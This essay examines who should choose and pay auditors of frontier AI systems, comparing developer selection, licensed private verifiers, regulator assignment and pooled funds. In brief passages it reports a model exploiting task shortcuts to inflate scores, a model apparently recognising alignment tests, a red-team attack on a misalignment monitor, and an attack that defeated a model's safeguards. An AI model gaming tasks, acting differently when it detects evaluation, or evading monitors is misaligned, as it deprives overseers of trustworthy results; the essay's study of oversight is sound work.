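# Who should choose the auditors of AI systems, and what those auditors need to see

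## What an audit of an AI system is, and who can choose the auditor

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an outside body checks the system, or the company that built it (the developer), against stated claims, standards or laws and reports a conclusion. Accountants do this for company accounts, and government inspectors do it for aircraft. The practice is new for AI, and the people working on it disagree about whether the developer or a public body should choose the auditor, and about how much of the developer's internal material the auditor has to see.

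On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. The broadcaster CNA reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, and that they may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic chose METR voluntarily, however, whereas banks do not pick their examiners. The French technology site Clubic notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company admits the parallel is imperfect.

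In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, has too few staff, and is too close to the company socially. Gyges was writing after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems). METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also doubts METR's independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

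Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected mixed reactions from security professionals. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the news the best he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would rather have the arrangement than not.

Most of these complaints would still apply if someone else chose the auditor. A regulator could also send just six people, or appoint METR, in which case the friendships would remain. Only Gyges's point about revocation concerns selection, meaning the power to appoint, renew and dismiss the auditor. That point would hold even if the audit team were large and brilliant and knew no one at the company.

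### Audits and evaluations

Auditors conventionally sort audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products, as many corporate AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner checks the supplier, or hires someone to do it, usually to see whether the supplier has kept to the contract. For example, a public agency might test facial recognition software for bias as part of buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose does the checking, typically against standards set in advance.

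These definitions come from *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which counts as third-party audits both reviews by an auditor the company chose and reviews by a regulator it cannot choose. Facebook, for example, engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar, while the US Food and Drug Administration examines medical AI tools before they reach the market.

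Raji and colleagues therefore add a second distinction. Internal oversight is done by people with a direct employment or contractual relationship with the audited company, and external oversight by people with no such tie. A consultant the company hires can count as a third party and still not be external. Read literally, the distinction also makes METR's six internal, since binding agreements with Anthropic govern their work. That seems too harsh, because nobody can see a company's confidential files without signing an agreement. But it does show that readers can learn little from words like "independent" and "third-party" until they know the terms of the arrangement.

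"Evaluation" is a looser word than "audit". Elliot Jones, who interviewed developers and independent assessors about evaluations, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that some experts treat audits as a type of evaluation and others treat evaluations as a type of audit. He provisionally defined an evaluation as an attempt to understand what a model can do, how it behaves and perhaps what wider effects it has. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models itself, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

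An audit compares an evaluation's results with something else, such as a claim by the developer. Suppose an evaluator asks a model a thousand questions about dangerous chemistry and finds that it answers forty of them usefully. This test is an evaluation. If the developer has stated that its safeguards block all but one in a thousand such answers, and an outside body checks that statement and reports that it is false, the test becomes evidence in an audit. An auditor would also check things that test scores don't show, such as whether the version tested was the version released.

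METR does work of both kinds. It has published reviews of individual sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. These reviews, which examine the company's own written case about danger, resemble audits. METR also reported a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found new vulnerabilities. That exercise is closer to an evaluation, of a safeguard instead of a model.

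*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses "auditing" in a broad sense that includes evaluations, inspections and monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which an auditor should have deep access to non-public information and use it to verify the developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. It also recommends that the audit cover the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the developer before any customer uses it, and a model's answers will not reveal a weak security team or a bad decision process.

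Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September 2026, as a pledge to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by hiring a group to run a few tests without applying a standard or reaching a verdict.

### How a developer makes a large language model

The dispute over access concerns training data, alignment code and annotator instructions, all of which developers use to build models. A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training.

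The first stage is pre-training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict each fragment of a passage from the fragments before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the step an immense number of times. The text makes up most of the training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a record of what the company discloses, the data for Claude 4 included pages that Anthropic's own web crawler collected, as well as material from data-labelling services and paid contractors.

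A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer a question or decline a dangerous one, and the second stage, alignment, is meant to fix that. People write model answers, and the developer trains on them much as before. Then raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. A common method fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

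1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if A leads by two points, they should prefer A about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can also come from other graders, such as a program that runs tests on code or a second language model that scores answers using a written rubric.

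Annotator instructions are the guidelines and rubrics that tell the people or models who write or rate these examples what a good answer looks like. Alignment code is the code, reward models, graders and settings that use the ratings to change the model's behaviour. An auditor might want both to find out why a model behaves as it does. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to favour answers that sound confident. The raters comply, the reward model learns the preference, and the finished model overstates what it knows. Someone who can only question the model may well notice the overconfidence, but would find it much harder to establish whether it came from the guidelines, the raters' own taste or a faulty grader, and whether the company intended it. Anthropic accepts that evaluators need to look beyond the models to how it trained them, yet it lists training information among the things too commercially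 sensitive to publish.

### Five powers

Auditor independence is often treated as a single quantity, but it is more useful to split it into five powers: choosing the auditor, paying the auditor, setting the scope of the work, granting access, and deciding what the public gets to read. Raji and colleagues use a similar scheme for audits outside AI, although they group selection and payment together under independence. Selection and payment can be separated, as in the Anthropic arrangements.

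Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly, at least for the first phase. This is the auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor's fee. Anthropic also chose METR, which states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluation work but acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which amounts to free use of their models. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for evaluations. Such pooled funding would prevent companies from using the fee to influence their auditors, but companies would still choose those auditors unless the fund's rules changed that.

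Even an independent auditor can miss serious problems if the audit's scope is too narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body with no stake in the products, regularly tested commercial facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed until 2019 that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The problem drew attention only after an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group.

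Access to information and control over publication both affect an audit. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed outside AI gave auditors some access to confidential information, for instance through a right to enter premises and inspect records, whereas outsiders who study AI products have struggled to get any. On publication, they cite HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled the release of the results. Conflicting accounts of the findings followed.

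| Power | Where the developer has it | Where someone else has it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Anthropic picked METR and Accenture | A public body would appoint firms from a pool (a proposal) | Anthropic; Stein and colleagues |
| Paying | Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes no compensation for evaluations | Clubic; METR |
| Setting the scope | Developers strongly influence the scope of assessments that use non-public information | A US federal standard governs audits of organic food producers | Brundage and colleagues; Raji and colleagues |
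| Granting access | Anthropic restricts what METR sees of its model architecture | Inspectors in other industries can enter premises and read records | Clubic; Raji and colleagues |
| Deciding what to publish | The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval | METR decides for itself, apart from narrow redactions | Infobae |

Different parties can hold these powers, but the effect of each power depends on who holds the others. A developer that has given up its veto over publication still has some influence over the auditor if it can decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Opinion shopping, which means switching auditors or threatening to in order to get a favourable report, requires only the power of selection. A government that appoints the auditor but lets the developer decide how much access to grant may get an impartial report based on very little evidence.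 According to Infobae, Anthropic's list of what evaluators need consists of expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and does not include appointment or dismissal.

### Types of auditor

Stein and colleagues classify auditors mainly by their relation to the developer. The first type is the developer auditing itself, and the second is outside auditors whom the developer selects or pays. The other types are independent of the developer: a public body that audits with its own staff, private auditors appointed by a public body, and academics or civil society groups acting on their own initiative. The dispute over who should choose auditors is mostly about public bodies, private auditors appointed by them, and private auditors hired by the developer.

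The phrase "selects or pays" covers cases that carry different risks. METR falls into that group because Anthropic selected it, although it receives no fee. A private firm that a regulator assigns to a developer would also fall into the group if the developer had to pay its bill, and it would count as a publicly appointed auditor too. As long as the regulator alone decides on renewal, the assigned firm has no reason to fear losing the client over a harsh report. Who appoints an auditor and who pays it therefore have to be established separately, whatever heading the auditor appears under.

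Different types of body can also each do part of a single audit. Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and they distinguish audits of a developer's governance, of its security and of the model itself. They also examined how nine auditing regimes in other high-risk industries, mostly American, share out the work. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio-frequency devices in telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

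Across the nine regimes, public bodies did more where the information was sensitive, checking compliance was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could be seriously harmed. They also did more in concentrated markets. Nine cases are few, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the regimes works. They assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor fits the conditions of the industry, so a government can learn from their comparison what others have done in similar circumstances, but much less about whether those choices were right.

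## The case for letting AI developers choose their auditors

Most people who want developers to choose their auditors would have them pick from private experts whom the government has approved to check AI systems. Their case starts from what they think governments do badly.

### Expertise and speed

Fathom, a nonprofit that has written model legislation for private verification, says in *IVOs in Action* that governments "lack the nimbleness, speed, and expertise needed to govern this technology alone". It doesn't trust developers to fill the gap either, because they often put speed ahead of safety, by choice or under pressure.

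The worry about expertise is reasonable. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given reliability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the raw results indicated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks it completed, and the figure fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes the episode, also cites a UK AISI test in which letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%. An auditor could therefore overstate a model's abilities by missing shortcuts, or understate them by setting the text limit too low.

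Some checks also need equipment that few outsiders have. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few organisations outside the major labs could run such experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiments. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others.

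In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) doubt that hiring more engineers would be enough for governments to oversee AI, because public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new oversight tools. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which their proposal would regulate.

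Few people have the expertise to audit AI systems, but some of them work in government. The UK's AISI, for example, found a single attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. A regulator could appoint the same experts a developer would, so supporters of developer choice also need to claim that the developer knows best which auditor suits which model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, comes close to assuming this. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes member firms using outside assessments "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the firm to judge when outside help is useful.

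Developers update models often, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version should not carry over to the next without a fresh review. A developer that can call back an auditor who already knows its systems will get that review sooner than one that waits for an agency to assign somebody. But a developer that controls the timetable can also give the auditor too little time. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times, which make it hard for evaluators to reach confident conclusions.

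### Trust between developer and auditor

The argument from trust is more relevant to who should choose. OpenAI says "sustained relationships built on trusted access" help evaluators keep up with new risks. It has given outside groups unreleased versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and reasoning traces, which are records of the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers.

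Reasoning traces can change how a test result should be interpreted. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when told, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove a capability or block its release. The model still answered correctly. In 52% of the samples, however, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the traces that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. The correct answers are less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested.

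Supporters infer that a developer will share such material more readily with auditors it knows and has chosen. This seems broadly plausible to me, since a company facing an unfamiliar inspector has good reason to involve its lawyers and share only what it must. But the Apollo case shows only that an auditor chosen by the developer can get deep access. An appointed auditor with a legal right to the same traces might have found the same thing.

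Trusted access also comes with conditions. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from the work, and they treat the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result. However, it still decides whom to engage for the next model.

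*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the developer and the evaluators agree on access rights, the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluators before the review begins. The developer would still choose the evaluators, but it would have less control over the review because it would find it harder to restrict access once they started to follow up a worrying finding.

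### Keeping politics out of the findings

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has argued that verification by private experts could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. On this view, elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable, and people whose jobs do not depend on those officials should decide whether a model meets the limit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop verifiers from deciding which risks deserve regulation, partly to calm fears that a group with an ideological agenda could capture the process.

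Fathom's polling shows some popular support for the idea, with 56% of the Americans it surveyed saying they would trust independent subject matter experts to develop safeguards for AI. But a preference for experts over politicians is only weak evidence about who should pick the experts.

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, calls the hope of insulating audits from politics fanciful in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, pointing out that vaccines are safe and have become political anyway. METR's experience also counts against Freedman's argument, since Anthropic chose METR and a former White House adviser still attacked METR's independence. Developer choice would stop an official from sending a hand-picked friend to inspect a particular company, but not from refusing a licence to an auditor whose findings were unwelcome. Combining developer choice with government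 licensing therefore moves the political risk to the licensing office, where it may or may not be smaller.

### How a licensed market would work

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. This central rule was already in an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

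They illustrate it with biological weapons. The government would announce when it expects to license companies that test models by attacking them, and the date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. It would then set up an expert group to judge the applicants. To win a licence, a company would have to show that its testing justifies high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make it easier for non-state groups to produce certain toxins. The expert group would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine licence holders often in the early years, and add more specific requirements or measurements as knowledge improves.

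Each developer picks a licensed testing company, signs a contract and pays. The company uses its own methods. It can require changes and, if the government has authorised it, collect fines. A developer that finds the service slow or expensive can move to a competitor. The government checks the testing companies and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because every licence holder must meet the government's standard. Any gain in quality, which supporters often credit to competition, would come from investment. A firm that found a better way of testing models could sell it to many developers, so investors would have a reason to fund the search. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety, and they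 see no sign that existing approaches will close the gap.

The market for private regulators could also cross borders. Suppose seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for demographic bias. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes jury-like panels. A country that distrusts the panels can license only the other six. A developer picks a regulator with licences in the countries where it wants to sell, and the governments don't have to agree on a single technical standard.

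In Fathom's voluntary version, described in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed groups called independent verification organizations check systems against them, and companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* calls the signal a "gold standard" seal and suggests that a state could also let the certifiers confer protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a narrower protection, covering only harm that customers cause by misusing a certified model. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers but does not require any developer to use one.

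The legal protection is meant to attract developers whom no law compels to take part. It also makes the choice of auditor more valuable to them, because a certificate from a lax auditor then saves them money on lawsuits over harm the auditor missed, as well as bringing some good publicity.

### Safeguards against a captive auditor

Serious supporters accept that a developer may try to pick a lenient auditor, and they propose rules to make this harder. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors and developers disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement to prevent opinion shopping. People moving between industry and auditing would have to observe a cooling-off period. Auditors would define their own measurements instead of simply confirming the ones the company prefers. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

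The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Separately, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for published assessments of how good the audits are. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, so this proposal for fairly strict supervision comes partly from prospective auditors and their advocates.

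Who should pay auditors is still unresolved. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives urgently need exploring. One option is in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, adds that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board.

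Two of these safeguards conflict with the argument from scarce expertise. Hadfield and Clark expect people who now build AI systems to leave and found private regulators, and see this as a main attraction of the market. A long cooling-off period would keep those people out. A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client is also hard to meet when there are few clients. An auditor that served five developers for equal fees would still depend on each for 20% of its income.

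Independence rules also work only if someone can check compliance. AEF-1 is a standard for third-party evaluations of developers' systems, and Kalkar and colleagues see a consensus forming around operating conditions of this kind. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 but had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contract terms were secret. The agreement in OpenAI's excerpts, for example, makes its own terms confidential. An independence standard for auditors chosen by developers would do little for outsiders unless it also required the parties to publish their contract terms.

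### What if the market rewards leniency?

Scholl thinks no set of rules will make the idea work. He argues that a verification organization that wants clients will enforce the minimum the government demands and put its effort into being fast and cheap. "Anything else is bad business," he writes. In many markets, buyers would object to light checking because, for example, they don't want their offices to burn down. But Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would regard it as a sign that the developer cares about features, since neither they nor the developer would bear all the harm from a disaster. Assigning verifiers at random would remove the temptation to please clients, but in his view it would also remove the competition that supporters expect to improve verification methods.

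Hadfield and Clark have a good reply to part of this. They want competition to make verification faster and cheaper, and licensing to maintain the standard. Scholl's objection therefore matters most if the government sets the standard too low, fails to notice when a verifier falls short of it, or notices and does nothing. Some of his examples are of inaction, such as the fine of just $745,000 that FTX's accountants faced after the cryptocurrency exchange failed. In discussing the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008, Hadfield and Clark stress the lack of government oversight, while Scholl stresses the banks' freedom to switch to a more compliant agency.

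Whether a government can notice that a verifier is careless depends largely on the kind of harm. It can count the crashes of self-driving cars and trace an excess to the firm that approved them. But until the first engineered pandemic happens, careless and careful verifiers will have the same record of zero. The government would have to judge their methods directly, which takes the scarce expertise that the scheme was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more technical staff of their own.

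The threat of losing a licence deters a verifier only if it believes the government might carry out the threat. Suppose a verifier gains an amount *g* by going easy on its clients, would lose business worth *V* if it lost its licence, and faces a probability *p* that the government will catch it and revoke the licence. Leniency loses money on average only if *p* × *V* is greater than *g*. If *V* is ten times *g*, the government needs to revoke more than one time in ten. If the penalty arrives ten years late, as Scholl says of the rating agencies, and the verifier discounts future money at 10% a year, the required probability rises to about 26%. If everyone knows that the government will never revoke a licence, *p* is zero and leniency is profitable however large *V* is.

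Hadfield and Clark agree that the threat of losing a license must be realistic. They suggest licensing enough private regulators that the government could do without any one of them, possibly capping market shares, and making it easy for clients to switch. Competing regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. They also expect the government's job to become simpler, because it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

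I find this last point persuasive for hiring software or banking, but much less so for the most capable models. Only a handful of companies build those, so the government might end up supervising about as many verifiers as developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. Officials would hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so could leave several developers without a verifier. Scholl says that governments have already held back from destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

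One possible solution is to enlarge the market. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to serve the many organisations that use AI as well as the few that build the leading models, which would give verifiers more clients and make it easier to replace any client they lose. It is unclear how much this would help with the leading models, since a firm that is good at checking a hospital's scheduling tool may be unable to assess biological weapons risks.

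The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would replace licensed verifiers with a requirement that developers carry liability insurance. Developers could presumably still choose their insurers, but an insurer that judged the risk carelessly would lose its own money even if no regulator acted. The insurance requirement would be hard to combine with the legal protection that Ball proposes and Fathom leaves open to states, because that protection would prevent some of the victims' lawsuits that give insurers a reason to check developers.

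## The case for having a public body choose them

People who want a public body to choose the auditor start from the auditor's dependence on the developer. An auditor that relies on the developer for its next job may lose more by writing an accurate but unwelcome report than by writing a careless one. An insurer has more reason to be accurate, because it loses its own money if it misjudges a developer.

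Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators have told her that they need to be careful "because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Her account is second-hand and doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding, but it fits the "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes.

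The evaluators she quotes worry about access at least as much as money. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, could not examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

Raji and colleagues reviewed research on audits in other fields and concluded that, ideally, companies should neither select nor directly pay their auditors. Their evidence includes a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them. For AI, they see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They also warn that if the developer picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may in practice be no different from a company checking itself.

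Raji and colleagues' survey of existing systems supports the proposal less directly. In six of the ten third-party systems they list, including those for company accounts and children's products, the audited party selects and pays the auditor. In the other four, a regulator selects and pays the auditors, but they are all public bodies. So none of the ten has a regulator assigning a private firm to audit a company that had no say in the choice. Three of the four public systems also act mainly on complaints or signs of risk instead of covering everyone, which they attribute to limited regulatory capacity.

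Stein and colleagues argue that who does an audit should depend on how critical it is. They judge this by the conditions under which public bodies played a larger role in other industries, such as uncertain risks and sensitive information. For highly critical audits, they put independence first and want a public body, or an auditor it appoints, to do the work. For less critical ones, they would let whoever already has the staff, skills and access do it.

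Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of the most capable AI models, especially tests with white-box access, which lets the tester inspect or modify a model's internal numbers. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, as well as black-box tests, in which the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. They based this division on rough measures, such as gauging how uncertain an industry's risks are partly by the length of its ISO standards.

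### When a soft report pays

A simple model shows how dependence on a client could affect an auditor, and what might counteract it. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or play it down. Let *q* be the chance that a harsh report loses the client, and *V* the value of the future business with that client. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches a soft report, and *L* the penalty if they do. (In the licensing example above, *V* covered all the business a firm would lose with its licence. Here it covers one client.)

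On average, a harsh report costs the auditor *q* × *V* and a soft one costs *p* × *L*. Softness therefore pays when

*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor's future business from the company it audits is worth $6 million. A harsh report has an even chance of losing that business, so its expected cost is 0.5 × $6 million, or $3 million. A soft report has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, which would cost the auditor $20 million, so its expected cost is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. An auditor that cared only about money would write the soft report.

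If a regulator assigns the auditor and decides on renewal, and the chance of losing the work over a harsh report therefore falls to 0.05, the harsh report costs the auditor $0.3 million and the soft one $1 million. But the regulator could also make the harsh report cost less than the soft one while leaving the choice of auditor with the developer. It could order backchecks, in which someone else repeats work the auditor has already done. If these raised the chance of catching a soft report to 0.2, the soft report would cost $4 million and the harsh one $3 million.

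Selection is one lever among several, and each of them has a point at which softness stops paying if the others stay where they were:

| Lever | Starting value (invented) | Softness stops paying at | What could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance that a harsh report loses the client | 0.5 | about 0.17 | A regulator appoints and renews the auditor |
| *V*, value of future business | $6 million | $2 million | Limits on how much one client may buy |
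| *p*, chance of catching a soft report | 0.05 | 0.15 | Backchecks |
| *L*, penalty for a soft report | $20 million | $60 million | Larger fines, loss of licence |

The penalty is hard to raise that far, because a small evaluator can't pay $60 million, and a fine larger than what it owns doesn't deter it any further.

Backchecks are demanding too. If a repeat inspection exposes a softened report only half the time, reaching a 0.2 chance of detection through backchecks alone requires rechecking 40% of all audits. The second inspector would also need the same version of the model and much the same access as the first, and the developer may have replaced that version by then.

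Future business with a client can be worth much more to an auditor than the audit fee. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture already runs Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code, a programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Raji and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors who hoped to sell a client other services gave more favourable reports, though one study found no such effect on expert reports for takeover targets.

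Public appointment would not remove this pressure, because the regulator would control only the audit work. If the consultancy also had $10 million of other business with the developer (another invented figure) and an even chance of losing it after a harsh report, such a report would cost it $5 million on average, whoever made the appointment. The regulator would also need to ban such side business or appoint only firms without any.

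The model leaves out professional pride and the new clients a firm might win through a reputation for toughness. It also assumes that auditors soften reports deliberately. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Familiarity may explain some of that leniency, and it could affect a government inspector as easily as a private one.

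### Assigning auditors

A regulator could keep a pool of qualified firms and draw one by lottery whenever an audit fell due. A firm's chance of future work would then not depend on what it reported, so *q* would fall close to zero. The developer would also gain little by cultivating any particular firm, since it couldn't know which firm would be drawn next.

Having a public body choose the auditors of AI is difficult because they are not interchangeable. Suppose a pool has twelve firms, and only two can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer will keep getting the same two for that work. If the rules also let it reject one firm because of a conflict of interest, it can in effect choose between them. The regulator will also be reluctant to expel either from the pool.

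Under a rota, each auditor would serve a fixed term with a developer and then move on. The developer could not shorten or extend the term. South Korea's financial regulators do something similar by designating auditors for certain companies at set intervals. A fixed term gives the auditor time to learn how a developer works. Raji and colleagues stress that merely understanding the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform might take significant time. They describe the evidence on compulsory rotation as mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh look but lacks its predecessor's knowledge. Replacing half of the team at a time would reduce this loss, but it would also let the remaining half pass on its habits.

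Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditing firms that are assigned work according to their expertise. This suits AI better than a pure lottery, because a biosecurity group would not end up reviewing a company's network security. But it gives officials more discretion, and they need some way of telling good auditors from bad ones. If they score auditors on a fixed checklist, auditors will adapt to it and their methods will become more alike. That would be a serious loss, because nobody has settled how to test for the worst risks.

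Under a milder scheme, the developer proposes an auditor from an approved list. The regulator checks the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and the appointment goes ahead unless the regulator objects. California took a small step towards such a list in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law creating a registry of evaluators.

A regulator's veto over hiring can keep out incompetent or obviously compromised auditors. It does little to change *q*, however, because the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one from the same list. A veto over dismissal would do more, because the developer would need the regulator's consent to drop an auditor before the end of a term. This takes the regulator little effort and leaves the initial choice with the developer, which may suit governments that lack the staff to run assignments. It would work only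 if the regulator refused some requests.

### Pooled funding

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie have the most detailed plan for paying auditors from a common pot. In Tech Policy Press, they propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That comes to about $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they give, $19 billion to $100 billion. They compare this with the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. The contribution would rise with spending, so a developer that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

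The fund, not the company, would both select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The nonprofit would set eligibility rules, such as good internal security and a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses, and approve a list of methods that could change over time. Assessors would rotate after a set period. They could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

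Having a public body choose the auditors matters more than pooling the fees. If each developer picked its own auditor, a firm that fell out of favour with a developer would still lose the fund's payment for that work, and neither side of the inequality would change.

Koivula and Tlaie's fund would also start out close to the industry, since the Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. A developer angry about a report could not dismiss the auditor, but if contributions were voluntary, it could stop paying into the fund and put every auditor's income at risk. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public budget and industry fees, and legally required fees would be less exposed to this pressure.

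Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, she fears a repeat of the credit rating agencies' failure before 2008. Anthropic also favours a pool but, Stanciuc reports, says it is paying Accenture directly for now because neither pooled nor government funding exists yet. It is unclear from this whether Anthropic would also let someone else choose its auditor.

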